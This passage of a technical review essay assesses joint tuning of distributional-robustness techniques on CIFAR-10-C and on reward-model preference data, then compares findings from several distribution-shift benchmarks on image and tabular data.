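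Leaving an environment out also leaves fewer to train on. If one of four environments is the target, each trial model trains on two and the final model trains on three, so the best strength for the trial models may not be the best for the final one. Zaveri lists this as one of several possible causes and doesn't claim to have separated them.

*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) tests whether models can recognise new combinations of familiar attributes. Models chosen using one held-out combination scored on average 9.97 points below the best possible choice, slightly worse than the 9.26-point gap with ordinary validation. This may be because a single combination is too small a sample of the new combinations a model could face.

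The loss from selecting a model by ordinary validation varies greatly by task. *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) reports that in five of six searches, the setting with the best validation score was not the best on at least one shifted test set, but it does not claim a measurable penalty. In *Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control* (2026), by contrast, many models that validation had not selected did well under shift. In the development stage of Zaveri's study, ordinary validation came within 0.9 points of the best of the 64 settings on average, so a better selection rule could have gained little. Ordinary validation can lose much more in the search of Hanselle and colleagues, because that search decides whether to protect the model at all.

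### What changed in the revised version

The revised version drops the seven tabular datasets and CelebA, along with the claim that joint tuning is a "reliable default". Its abstract says that the preferred method depends on the task, the measure and the validation data, and that suitably selected combinations "often outperform the best single method". This claim is more cautious, and it depends heavily on the combinations being "suitably selected".

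Hanselle and colleagues now train a whole ResNet-18 network on 40,000 clean CIFAR-10 photographs and hold out another 10,000 for validation. They test it on CIFAR-10-C at the middle of five severity levels. For preferences, they again test the shift from helpfulness to harmlessness comparisons. They search 32 combinations of techniques on the photographs and 48 on the preferences.

The table gives error rates for each kind of validation data, from ordinary data to the target shift itself. The last column shows the technique that turned out best on each dataset, W-DRO for photographs and vicinal noise (VRM) for preferences, with only its strength left to the validation data:

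| Validation data | Best single technique the search could find | Best combination the search could find | Right technique known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photographs | 0.244 | 0.240 | 0.195 |
| Other corruption groups | 0.167 | 0.148 | 0.167 |
| Same corruption group | 0.140 | 0.122 | 0.142 |
| Helpfulness comparisons | 0.480 | 0.474 | 0.388 |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 0.386 | 0.321 | 0.386 |

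### Ordinary validation data

With clean photographs, the joint search was 4.5 points worse than W-DRO, and with helpfulness comparisons it was 8.6 points worse than VRM. Knowing the right technique clearly helped more than having access to all of them. The paper compares the combination with the best single technique that the same search could find, and the combination scores 0.4 and 0.6 points higher. That is the right comparison for a developer who doesn't know which technique to use, but it is weak evidence for joint tuning because the search chooses a poor single technique.

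A random pick is a better baseline for such a developer. Picking one technique at random and tuning only its strength on ordinary data gives an expected error of 0.239 on the photographs (the average over five techniques) and 0.451 on the preference data (the average over six). The joint search got 0.240 and 0.474, so on these two datasets, a search with uninformative validation data was no better than choosing a method at random.

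VRM does so well even when the same helpfulness comparisons are used to choose its strength, probably because the range of strengths excludes very weak noise. On the preference data, the weakest permitted noise is about a third as long as the typical distance between two randomly chosen inputs, and the strongest is about six times that distance. A developer who has committed to VRM therefore gets substantial protection whichever strength scores best on the validation data. The joint search can instead select ERM or a technique that changes little, and ordinary validation data provide no reason to avoid those options.

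The selected configurations on the photographs fit this explanation. With clean validation data, the joint search included W-DRO in 16 of 36 selections. With shifted data of either kind, it included W-DRO in all 72. (The paper's text says that clean validation data led to the KL tilt alone, but its table of selections has no KL tilt in that row, so the text may describe an earlier set of runs.)

The comparison with a known technique relies on hindsight. The literature would not have clearly led a developer to W-DRO for corrupted photographs. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) found that training with Gaussian noise beat adversarial training on CIFAR-10-C overall, while *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) found adversarial training best. A developer who followed the first paper would have chosen VRM, which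 had an error of 0.250 with clean validation data, almost the same as ERM's 0.251. For the preference data, it is hard to see why a developer would have chosen VRM beforehand.

The combination kept its advantage without shifted data on only one measure, the Brier score, which assesses the quality of predicted probabilities. The search chooses a separate configuration for each measure. When Hanselle and colleagues chose by the Brier score on clean photographs, the combination scored 0.284 on corrupted ones, better than W-DRO's 0.308. One reason may be that the Brier score uses the model's confidence on every image, while the error rate counts only right and wrong answers and can hardly separate models that all do well on clean data.

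However, this is unreliable, because small differences in validation score can lead to the choice of very different models. In one complete run of all 32 combinations, the combination with the lowest logarithmic loss on clean data (0.176) had an error of 0.167 on corrupted photographs. The KL tilt alone had the next lowest loss (0.179), but its error on those photographs was 0.247.

### Switching everything on

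The best evidence for combining techniques comes from a test in which the search didn't have to choose among them. Hanselle and colleagues fixed six sets of techniques, chose the strengths on clean validation data, and trained each model five times:

| Techniques | Error on corrupted photographs | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.246 | 0.158 |
| W-DRO | 0.200 | 0.121 |
| W-DRO and VRM | 0.182 | 0.106 |
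| W-DRO, VRM and label smoothing | 0.183 | 0.094 |
| All five, with label relaxation | 0.178 | 0.075 |
| All five, with label smoothing | 0.162 | 0.035 |

The standard deviation between runs was at most 0.004, so the 3.8-point gap between W-DRO and the full set is far larger than the variation between runs. The strengths were set without shifted data, so combining techniques can work without shifted validation data. Choosing which techniques to include was the step that failed with ordinary validation data.

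The complete list of 32 combinations supports this. The 16 that include W-DRO have errors between 0.157 and 0.208, while the 16 without it have errors between 0.228 and 0.251. Every combination that adds something to W-DRO has a lower error than W-DRO alone. A developer who can't tell which technique will work best therefore mainly needs to include W-DRO, and using every technique guarantees that.

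Adding techniques stops lowering the best achievable error at three:

| Number of techniques | Lowest error | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.208 | 0.237 |
| 2 | 0.173 | 0.217 |
| 3 | 0.157 | 0.195 |
| 4 | 0.158 | 0.180 |
| 5 | 0.163 | 0.163 |

Hanselle and colleagues emphasise the lowest errors and conclude that the gains come from selecting suitable combinations. But finding the best combination of three methods requires corrupted test data. A developer who picked a combination at random could expect the average error for that size, which keeps falling up to five methods, mostly because larger combinations are more likely to contain W-DRO. The full set is only 0.6 points worse than the best combination of three.

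This suggests a simpler default than joint tuning, which is to leave all the techniques on and tune only their strengths. Nobody designed an experiment to test this default, and the evidence for it comes from one dataset where one technique dominates. The five repeated runs cover only the photographs, so it is unclear whether using all the techniques would also have come close to VRM's error on the preference data.

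### Other corruptions as validation data

The most encouraging result for joint tuning came from validating on other corruption groups, for example using blur, weather and digital effects for validation and noise for the test. The combination had an average error of 0.148, which is 1.9 points lower than W-DRO with the same validation data. This closes more than three quarters of the gap between validating on clean photographs (0.240) and validating on the tested corruption group (0.122).

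The type of validation data mattered more than the number of techniques. Validating on other corruptions instead of clean photographs lowered the combination's error by 9.2 points, while allowing combinations instead of single techniques lowered error by 1.9. W-DRO with validation data from the right group (0.142) did slightly better than the combination with data from other groups.

The gains are also uneven. These are the errors of the joint search, averaged over three repetitions of the experiment:

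| Corruption in the test | Validation on clean photographs | Validation on the other groups | Validation on the same group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.447 | 0.215 | 0.140 |
| Blur | 0.232 | 0.141 | 0.138 |
| Weather | 0.142 | 0.119 | 0.108 |
| Digital | 0.140 | 0.119 | 0.100 |

Nearly two thirds of the total improvement from other-group validation comes from noise, where the configurations chosen on clean photographs were very poor. For weather and digital effects, the improvement is about 2 points, and in one of the three repetitions the error rose instead, from 0.127 to 0.128 on weather and from 0.123 to 0.134 on digital effects. This repetition contradicts the paper's claim that validation on other groups improved the result for every group.

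The same repetition shows how much ordinary validation depends on luck. Its average error with clean validation data was 0.203, compared with about 0.26 in the other two. A developer runs the search once, so they can't know whether that run was a lucky one.

Hanselle and colleagues also tested a milder mismatch between validation and test data, choosing configurations on the lowest severity of all 19 corruptions and testing them on the highest. The average error was 0.275, compared with 0.418 for clean validation data and 0.254 for validation data at the highest severity. Lightly corrupted validation photographs would have given most of the benefit to a developer who expected poor image quality but didn't know how poor it would be.

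Two differences may explain why other shifts helped here but did so little for Zaveri. First, no training data was removed. Every model trained on the same clean photographs, and only the validation images changed. Second, the artificial corruptions may have more in common than natural environments do, since W-DRO and Mixup help against most of them. All 36 selections made on other groups included both methods. Choosing W-DRO because it helps with blur therefore tends to help with noise too, but a method chosen using data from one hospital may not help at another.

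The selection and test data also overlap. All the corruptions start from the same 10,000 test photographs, and about half of the photographs used to test one corruption appear, differently corrupted, in the selection data. Making the overlap complete didn't change the share of the gap that other-group validation closed, so the overlap probably doesn't explain the result.

### Fog and contrast

Averages over 19 corruptions hide cases where the strongest technique raises the error. For each corruption, Hanselle and colleagues compared the 16 combinations that include a technique with the 16 that don't. W-DRO lowered the error on 15 corruptions but raised it by 6.2 points on reduced contrast and 2.6 points on fog. The KL tilt helped on five corruptions and hurt on four. These effects remained significant after correction for 95 tests.

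The weakness on fog and contrast is an old finding. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) reported that adversarial training lowered accuracy on the most severe contrast corruption from 85.66% to 55.29%. According to the paper, random noise mainly disturbs the fine patterns in an image, whereas fog and low contrast mainly affect the coarse ones. It argues that training with noise or adversarial changes makes a model less sensitive to fine patterns but more dependent on coarse ones, and so more vulnerable to fog and low contrast. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* found that adversarial training with an $\ell_2$ limit improved the average for each group of corruptions, but accuracy on fog and contrast got worse with every method tested.

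The search by groups can't protect a developer against this. Fog belongs to the weather group and contrast to the digital group, and W-DRO helps enough on the other members of those groups that the search always selected it, even when validated on the right group. A company whose cameras mostly face fog would need foggy validation images. If it had only a general collection of corrupted images, the search would probably select W-DRO, which makes performance in fog worse.

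### A larger pool of candidates

The revised version gives each combination an equal budget, so the joint search gets many more tries overall. On the photographs, it can choose from 249 configurations (ERM plus eight settings for each of the 31 other combinations). The search over single techniques has 41, and a developer committed to W-DRO has eight. On the preference data, the corresponding numbers are 1,505, 193 and 32.

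A larger pool helps even if combinations are no better on average. If the quality of configurations followed a bell curve and the validation data ranked them perfectly, the best of 41 would typically be 2.2 standard deviations better than average, and the best of 249 would be 2.8. Hanselle and colleagues report results on data they didn't use for selection, which prevents a lucky validation score from counting as an improvement but doesn't remove the advantage of having more candidates.

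The larger pool can't fully explain the advantage on the photographs. Each of the 32 combinations had the same eight tries, and W-DRO did worse than every combination that added something to it. The full set reached its best setting on the third try, so it didn't benefit from a long search. But the researchers had set W-DRO's range of strengths on clean data, which may have put it at a disadvantage. A combination can make up for a radius that is too small by adding noise or Mixup, an option W-DRO alone doesn't have. A fairer test with shifted validation data would give W-DRO 249 tries and a wider range.

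No comparison with equal candidate pools exists for the preference data, so the combination's 6.5-point lead with harmlessness comparisons could come from the techniques working together, from the 1,505 candidates, or from both.

### How much the preference result can show

The revised version also reports only one run of the preference experiment. In the first version, the best baseline's accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 5.6 points. If the revised reward models vary as much, a 6.5-point lead from one run is suggestive at best.

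With ordinary validation data, the error rates are also close to the 50% expected from a coin toss. ERM got 49.0% of the harmlessness pairs wrong and the joint search 47.4%, even though the frozen network underneath had already been trained on harmlessness judgments. The small model on top seems to have lost that information while learning about helpfulness.

That may be why heavy noise helped so much. It hides weak signals in the 1,024 numbers and leaves the model only the strongest ones. If the network's earlier training had made general response quality, including harmlessness, one of the strongest signals, VRM would have pushed the small model back towards it. Hanselle and colleagues don't test this explanation, but if it is right, VRM's success depends on the network's earlier exposure to HH-RLHF.

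OpenAssistant reports an error of about 31% for the complete network on Anthropic's validation comparisons. The best combination, chosen on harmlessness data, had an error of 32.1% on the harmlessness test, which is not the same set of comparisons. Still, all the tuning may have recovered little more than what the network could already do before the researchers replaced its scoring layer.

The oracle also uses half of the harmlessness set, about 21,000 labelled comparisons from the target environment, while the reward model trained on about 30,000. Anyone with that many labels from the new environment would train on most of them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz make the same point about benchmarks in which a model must classify cartoons after seeing only photographs, since labelling some cartoons would be the easiest solution in practice.

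Joint tuning would be more attractive with a smaller sample. About 500 labelled comparisons are too few to train a good reward model from scratch, but enough to tell an error of 0.32 from one of 0.39 with reasonable confidence. Choosing among 1,505 configurations takes more labels, because some of so many candidates will look good by luck. A developer with 500 labels might do better to compare a short list, such as ERM, each single technique and the full set.

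### Choosing with unlabelled data

When labels from the new environment are unavailable, the inputs alone can sometimes guide the search. One method, which *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes, gives each validation example a weight equal to how much more common its input is in deployment than in training:

$$\hat V=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} w(x_i)\,\ell(h(x_i),y_i),\qquad w(x)=\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

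Here $m$ is the number of validation examples, and $p$ and $q$ are the densities of inputs in training and deployment. If programming questions make up 2% of the annotated prompts and 50% of the real ones, each gets a weight of 25. The weighting corrects the validation score as long as the right answers haven't changed and the validation data contain every kind of input that will occur. A set of clean photographs contains no blurred ones, so no weights could have turned it into useful validation data for CIFAR-10-C.

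*Transductive Model Selection under Prior Probability Shift* (2025) instead chooses a model for one batch of unlabelled deployment data, assuming that only the class proportions have changed. *Goal-Oriented Influence-Maximizing Data Acquisition for Learning and Optimization* (2026) estimates how each setting would affect the loss on unlabelled target inputs. In its experiment, where the target contained only some of the classes, this method found better settings than standard searches. Such methods could replace the labelled target data in a joint search, but a developer would first have to know what kind of shift to correct for.

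## Do large benchmarks find methods that work across many shifts?

One research group ran the experiments on joint tuning, using eleven datasets. Larger benchmarks by other groups don't include joint tuning, but they test one of its premises, that a specialised method helps mainly against the failure it was designed for. If some ordinary method helped against most shifts, a developer could use that method and skip the search.

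### Shifts that occur together

*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 algorithms on 168 pairs of training and test sets from eight image datasets, using more than 100,000 models. It covered three kinds of shift: spurious correlations, attribute values that are rare in training, and attribute values missing from training.

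In five of the datasets, the researchers created the shifts by choosing which images to train on. One of these, dSprites, contains simple shapes that vary in colour, size and background. To combine two shifts, they might train on red squares, yellow ellipses and blue hearts (plus 1% counterexamples), all on orange or green backgrounds. The test set contains every combination equally often, including squares on purple backgrounds. Each of the five datasets gives 9 pairs with a single shift and 24 with two or three. The remaining three pairs have natural shifts: wildlife photographs from new camera locations (iWildCam), satellite images from other regions and years (fMoW), and the tissue images of Camelyon17.

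Accuracy usually fell as the number of shifts grew. The exception was spurious correlation, which alone reduced accuracy more than the other two shifts combined, and adding either of them barely reduced it further. Presumably a model that already classifies shapes by their colour loses little more accuracy when the background also changes. This somewhat weakens the case for covering many shifts, because one shift can cause most of the accuracy loss even when several are present.

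Jeon and colleagues also found that a method that helped with one shift tended to help with the others, even if it was designed for only one. For instance, de-biasing methods target spurious correlations, but their effects extended to other shifts. Taken at face value, this contradicts the premise that specialised methods help only with the shift they target.

The consistent gains across shifts may partly reflect a shortage of training data in all the experiments. The augmentation methods, which randomly alter the training images, all raised accuracy even when there was no shift. The training sets had about 1,100 images for dSprites, 227 for CelebA under a spurious correlation and 65 for Shapes3D, a set of rendered objects. With so little data, a technique that makes up for scarcity should help under every shift. Jeon and colleagues saw a similar overall trend with larger training sets, but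 these had at most 194 images in that Shapes3D setting.

### What augmentation and pretraining add

Simple methods did best overall. Heuristic augmentation changes training images by ready-made rules, such as cropping, rotating or recolouring them. AugMix, RandAugment and AutoAugment are popular collections of such rules. Pretraining starts the network from weights learned on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. "Created" refers to the five datasets with artificial shifts and "natural" to the other three.

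| Method | Created, from scratch | Created, pretrained | Natural, from scratch | Natural, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet18 | 62.4 | 81.5 | 53.9 | 61.6 |
| Augmentation (four methods) | 69.8 | 83.7 | 51.2 | 68.3 |
| De-biasing | 64.7 | 77.8 | 47.9 | 61.5 |
| Worst-case methods, including Group DRO | 61.6 | 78.5 | 44.3 | 63.3 |
| Generalising from a single domain | 63.2 | 80.7 | 53.4 | 67.8 |
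| General out-of-distribution methods | 60.5 | 81.0 | 47.6 | 63.9 |

On the created shifts, pretraining helped by far the most, raising the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet18 by 19 points. Augmentation added 7.4 points on its own but only 2.2 on top of pretraining, so their benefits partly overlapped.

On the natural shifts, augmentation and pretraining complement each other. Augmentation alone lowered accuracy by 2.7 points and pretraining alone raised it by 7.7, but together they raised it by 14.4. The uncertainty on the ResNet18 figures is about 2 points, so the loss from augmentation alone may not be real, but the gain from the pair is much larger than the uncertainty. As with label smoothing on CIFAR-10-C, a developer who tried augmentation alone on these three datasets would have dropped it.

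Jeon and colleagues conclude that augmentation performs best on both synthetic and real-world data. On the natural shifts, however, augmentation did worse than the ordinary ResNet18 when the models were not pretrained. With pretraining, augmentation led the methods for single domains by only 0.5 points, and the best individual model was a vision transformer with no robustness technique (70.9%, compared with 70.3% for AutoAugment). Any overall average also mostly reflects the created shifts, which account for 165 of the 168 pairs.

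Two of the tested methods, ADA and Group DRO, resemble parts of the joint procedure. ADA adds adversarially altered inputs to the training data, much as W-DRO does. With pretraining, ADA raised accuracy by 8.1 points on the natural shifts but lowered it by 1.3 points on the created ones. Group DRO, also with pretraining, raised accuracy by 2.8 points on the natural shifts and lowered it by 0.3 points on the created ones. Neither is a reliable default on this evidence. Jeon and colleagues combined each method with pretraining but not with other robustness methods, so we can't tell from their study whether ADA and augmentation together would do better than either alone.

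### Models that had never seen the task

The study also tested several general-purpose models, from CLIP to GPT-4o, without training them on the task. They averaged 82.3% on the created shifts, about the same as the pretrained networks, but only 32.2% on the natural ones. GPT-4o reached at best 52% on iWildCam, 26% on fMoW and 58% on Camelyon17, where guessing would give about 50%.

These figures are hard to interpret as a measure of robustness. A model that can't recognise a tumour in any hospital's images will also fail at a new hospital, but not because the hospital changed. The accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 on dSprites ranged from 49% to 86% depending on the wording of the prompt, and Jeon and colleagues report the best result for each model. The models date from 2021 to 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

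Large pretrained vision models still need testing. Gupta and Passerone (2025) survey them in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* and describe them as vulnerable to distribution shifts, noisy or distorted inputs and adversarial changes.

### Earlier benchmarks found no all-round method

Wiles and colleagues had studied the same three shifts one at a time, with 19 methods, six datasets and more than 85,000 models. They also found pretraining and augmentation useful, but the best method changed with the shift and the dataset. Under spurious correlations, the best method was CycleGAN, a network that learns to change the nuisance attribute in an image. Using it requires knowing which attribute to change, so it suits a developer who has already identified the problem. When some values were rare, pretraining did best. Pretraining also did well on unseen values overall, but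 not on Camelyon17 or iWildCam. Augmentation or DANN did best on Camelyon17, and a vision transformer or even a simple multilayer network did best on iWildCam.

This study also varied the amount of label noise. The 19 methods kept roughly the same ranking as the labels got worse, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who has to choose a method without knowing how noisy the labels are. However, none of the methods was designed for wrong labels, so the study doesn't show whether a label technique such as relaxation would have beaten them all.

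The two studies seem to disagree about scarce data. Wiles and colleagues found that heuristic augmentation did poorly when they shrank the training set, while pretraining and CycleGAN still did well. Jeon and colleagues found augmentation highly effective on sets of a few hundred images. It isn't clear why the results differ. If scarcity made augmentation less useful in the earlier study, it probably can't explain all of augmentation's success in the later one.

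A sharper division between shifts comes from Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*. They distinguish diversity shift, in which features appear that are absent from the other environment, from correlation shift, in which familiar features relate differently to the label. Let $z$ stand for features that don't determine the right answer, with density $p$ in training and $q$ in the test. If $S$ contains the features that occur in only one environment and $T$ those that occur in both, the two amounts are

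$$D_{\mathrm{div}}=\frac12\int_S |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz$$

$$D_{\mathrm{cor}}=\frac12\int_T \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y |p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz$$

Diversity shift and correlation shift both lie between 0 and 1. If 30% of the test photographs show animals on snow and no training photograph does, the diversity shift is 0.15. For correlation shift, suppose half of the photographs show grass and half show sand in both the training and test environments. If cows appear in 90% of the grass photographs and 10% of the sand photographs in training, but in 50% of each in testing, the correlation shift is 0.4. Ye and colleagues estimate both amounts by training a network to tell the two environments apart. This requires labelled data from each environment, so a developer can use the measure only after a pilot.

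Most of the measured datasets had mainly one kind of shift, and most algorithms beat ERM on at most one kind. The differences were small, however, so this is weak evidence that methods are narrow. On the four datasets with mainly diversity shift, ERM averaged 70.5%. Only one of the 15 other algorithms did better, at 71.1%, and all but one of the rest were within 1.6 points of ERM. With gaps this small, an algorithm can score just above ERM on one kind of shift and just below it on the other without being better suited to either.

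In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues compared 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of photographs, chest X-rays and text. They distinguished four types of shift: spurious correlations, rare attributes, rare classes and attributes missing from training. They found that existing algorithms improved results on the worst-off subgroup for only some of these types. By their classification, half the datasets contain more than one type. Waterbirds, which researchers usually treat as a test of spurious correlation, also has unevenly distributed attributes and classes.

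They also report a conflict between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision, where precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct. A model that flags more X-rays as abnormal may miss fewer sick patients in a neglected group, but more of the patients it flags will be healthy. A method can therefore do well on one measure across many shifts and still do poorly on another.

### Why the conclusions differ

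These studies conflict less than they appear to from their summaries. Jeon and colleagues also found that most purpose-built algorithms add little. Their positive result mainly concerns augmentation and pretraining, while Ye and colleagues compared purpose-built algorithms and tested no heuristic augmentation except a form of Mixup.

The results also depend on how each group built its shifts. Ye and colleagues compared one set of datasets with another, so an algorithm that does well on diversity shift may just suit those four datasets. Jeon and colleagues made every kind of shift from the same images, which gives a cleaner comparison but more artificial shifts. Even with the same images, the choice of which attribute to predict can decide the result. When Wiles and colleagues had methods predict the colour of a dSprites shape instead of its form, every method generalised perfectly to unseen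 values of the other attribute.

The studies also used different baselines. Wiles and colleagues already oversampled rare combinations of attributes when training their standard networks, which leaves less for a reweighting method to improve. Jeon and colleagues measured improvements over an ordinary ResNet18.

Averages also hide differences between datasets. A method that gains 10 points on each of three datasets and loses 6 on a fourth has an average gain of 6 points, so it looks broadly effective if only the average is reported. That average is useful to someone who will face all four situations, but a hospital faces only its own. Wiles and colleagues reached their more pessimistic conclusion partly by looking at datasets separately. They argue that nobody can pick the best method from the dataset alone, although OOD-Chameleon has since had some success at this when the shift is a change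 in group proportions.

### Tables are different

Most of the general approach from image research can't be used on tabular data, because blurring and rotation have no meaningful equivalent for a spreadsheet row. The usual strong baselines are boosted decision trees such as XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, which add up the predictions of many small trees.

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) compared 19 methods on 15 tasks, with 100 tuning trials per method and task. No method consistently beat the boosted trees on shifted data. Several robust methods had a smaller gap between ordinary and shifted accuracy, but this was because they did worse on ordinary data. Judging robustness by the size of the gap can therefore favor the worse model. For example, a model that falls from 84% to 80% has a smaller gap than one that falls from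 90% to 80%, but it is less accurate before the shift and no more accurate after it.

One weakness of the comparison is that the robust methods trained neural networks, while the strongest baselines were trees. Gardner and colleagues also tried a few hybrids that paired robust losses such as Group DRO with newer network designs. These early tests didn't change the overall conclusion, though the researchers say hybrids deserve a fuller evaluation.

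Accuracy dropped more where the share of positive labels had changed more (a correlation of about 0.7), yet methods designed for changed label shares often lowered accuracy on both ordinary and shifted data. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that large drops on tabular data mostly come from a changed relation between inputs and labels. The share of positive labels can change only if the inputs change, their relation to the label changes, or both. If fewer people in a new state have health insurance because its rules differ, a method that corrects only for the new share won't identify which people the rules exclude. The evidence from the TableShift tasks isn't settled, however, as Gardner and colleagues suggest in an exploratory analysis that changed inputs may explain more of the remaining drop than a changed relation does.

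Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, examined 7,650 pairs of environments from three tabular datasets. They also found that changes in the relation between inputs and labels are more prevalent in tables, whereas changes in the inputs dominate in images. This may be the main reason augmentation works for photographs. It can show a network more kinds of input, but every altered copy keeps its old label, so it cannot help when the correct label for an input changes.

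The two groups also disagree about whether models with higher ordinary accuracy are more accurate under shift. Gardner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 across all tasks and methods. Liu and colleagues examined one pair of environments at a time, using 22 algorithms with 200 settings each. Ordinary accuracy explained 75% of the variation in shifted accuracy for insurance data from different years, but only 4% for road accidents in California and Oregon. Pooling the tasks probably accounts for part of the difference. An easy task tends to be easy in both environments, which produces a correlation even if the more accurate models within each task are not consistently better under shift. For a developer with one task, the most accurate model may therefore not be the most robust.

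A later version of this study, published in *Management Science* in 2026, covers 45 methods, 172 pairs of environments and about 90,000 configurations. Robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. The type of model and the tuning of its ordinary settings mattered more than the ambiguity set. This suggests that joint tuning on tabular data should choose between trees and neural networks before choosing between KL-DRO and W-DRO. The procedure of Hanselle and colleagues can't include ordinary trees without modification, because its W-DRO stage needs gradients with respect to the inputs.

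Pretrained models for tables have shown only a modest advantage so far. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) compares several on five datasets. The average worst-group score was 47.5 for the pretrained model TabICL, 46.0 for XGBoost and 44.7 for an ordinary neural network.

### A general recipe instead of a robustness objective

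The image results suggest an alternative to both specialised and combined methods, which is to train a good pretrained network with standard augmentation and the ordinary loss. This requires no ambiguity set, stance or group labels. Pretrained weights are often free to download, and most augmentation takes little extra time, unlike the search for harmful perturbations in W-DRO.

The training data alone contain no information about the coming shift, but this recipe adds outside information. ImageNet contains objects in many settings that a small training set lacks, and each augmentation rule is based on someone's belief about what doesn't affect the label. If a developer turns a photograph of a cow upside down and keeps the label, the network learns that orientation is irrelevant, even if the original data contain no upside-down cows.

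The main objection to relying on augmentation is that it helps most when it resembles the change the model will meet. Wiles and colleagues found that random colour changes were essential on two synthetic datasets, where colour was the nuisance, but harmful on Camelyon17. They suggest that a network may waste capacity on variation that never occurs. Developers therefore still have to guess which shift the model will meet, but they do so by choosing image transformations instead of a loss function. Wiles and colleagues consider it an open question how to choose these transformations without trying every combination. Joint tuning tries to answer much the same question for robustness techniques.

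Pretraining has a similar limit. It helps when the pretraining data contain the variation that matters, which is more likely for images of animals than for images of stained tissue. Wiles and colleagues found that it didn't always help on Camelyon17 or iWildCam.

Still, the bet is often a good one, and joint tuning ought to beat it before anyone recommends the extra search. Neither version of the paper by Hanselle and colleagues compares joint tuning with AugMix or AutoAugment on a fully trained, pretrained network. The two approaches could also be combined. The joint procedure already starts by adding noise or Mixup to each batch, so a developer could add standard augmentation at that stage and begin with pretrained weights. The remaining techniques would then have to improve on a much stronger starting point than the clean CIFAR-10 model, and they might well help less, as augmentation did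 on the shifts created by Jeon and colleagues.

### Failures that the benchmarks don't combine

The table shows which failures each large benchmark covers.

| Benchmark | Data | Several shifts together | Amount of label noise varied | Adversarial inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiles and colleagues | Images | No | Yes | No |
| Ye and colleagues | Images | As they occur in each dataset | No | No |
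| *Change is Hard* | Photographs, X-rays, text | In half of the datasets | No | No |
| Gardner and colleagues | Tables | As they occur in each dataset | No | No |
| Jeon and colleagues | Images | Yes, by design | No | No |

The most obvious gap is that none of these benchmarks combines a distribution shift with wrong labels and perturbed inputs, the situation that would favour a combined method. They also don't systematically train one model with several robustness techniques. They test how broadly single methods work, but several narrow methods combined might still cover more than the broadest single one.

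Benchmarks cover text less than images. *Change is Hard* includes online comments, sentence pairs and clinical notes, and *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes two language benchmarks. BOSS uses sentence embeddings to measure how far apart two text datasets are, and GLUE-X collects out-of-distribution tests of language understanding. None of the large benchmarks in the table includes human preferences between chatbot responses, so the only evidence on joint tuning for reward models still comes from the shift from helpfulness to harmlessness.

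Researchers could close much of this gap for images with little work. They could take the shifts Jeon and colleagues created, flip a quarter of the training labels, and compare joint tuning with ordinary training, using the same pretrained weights and augmentation for both.
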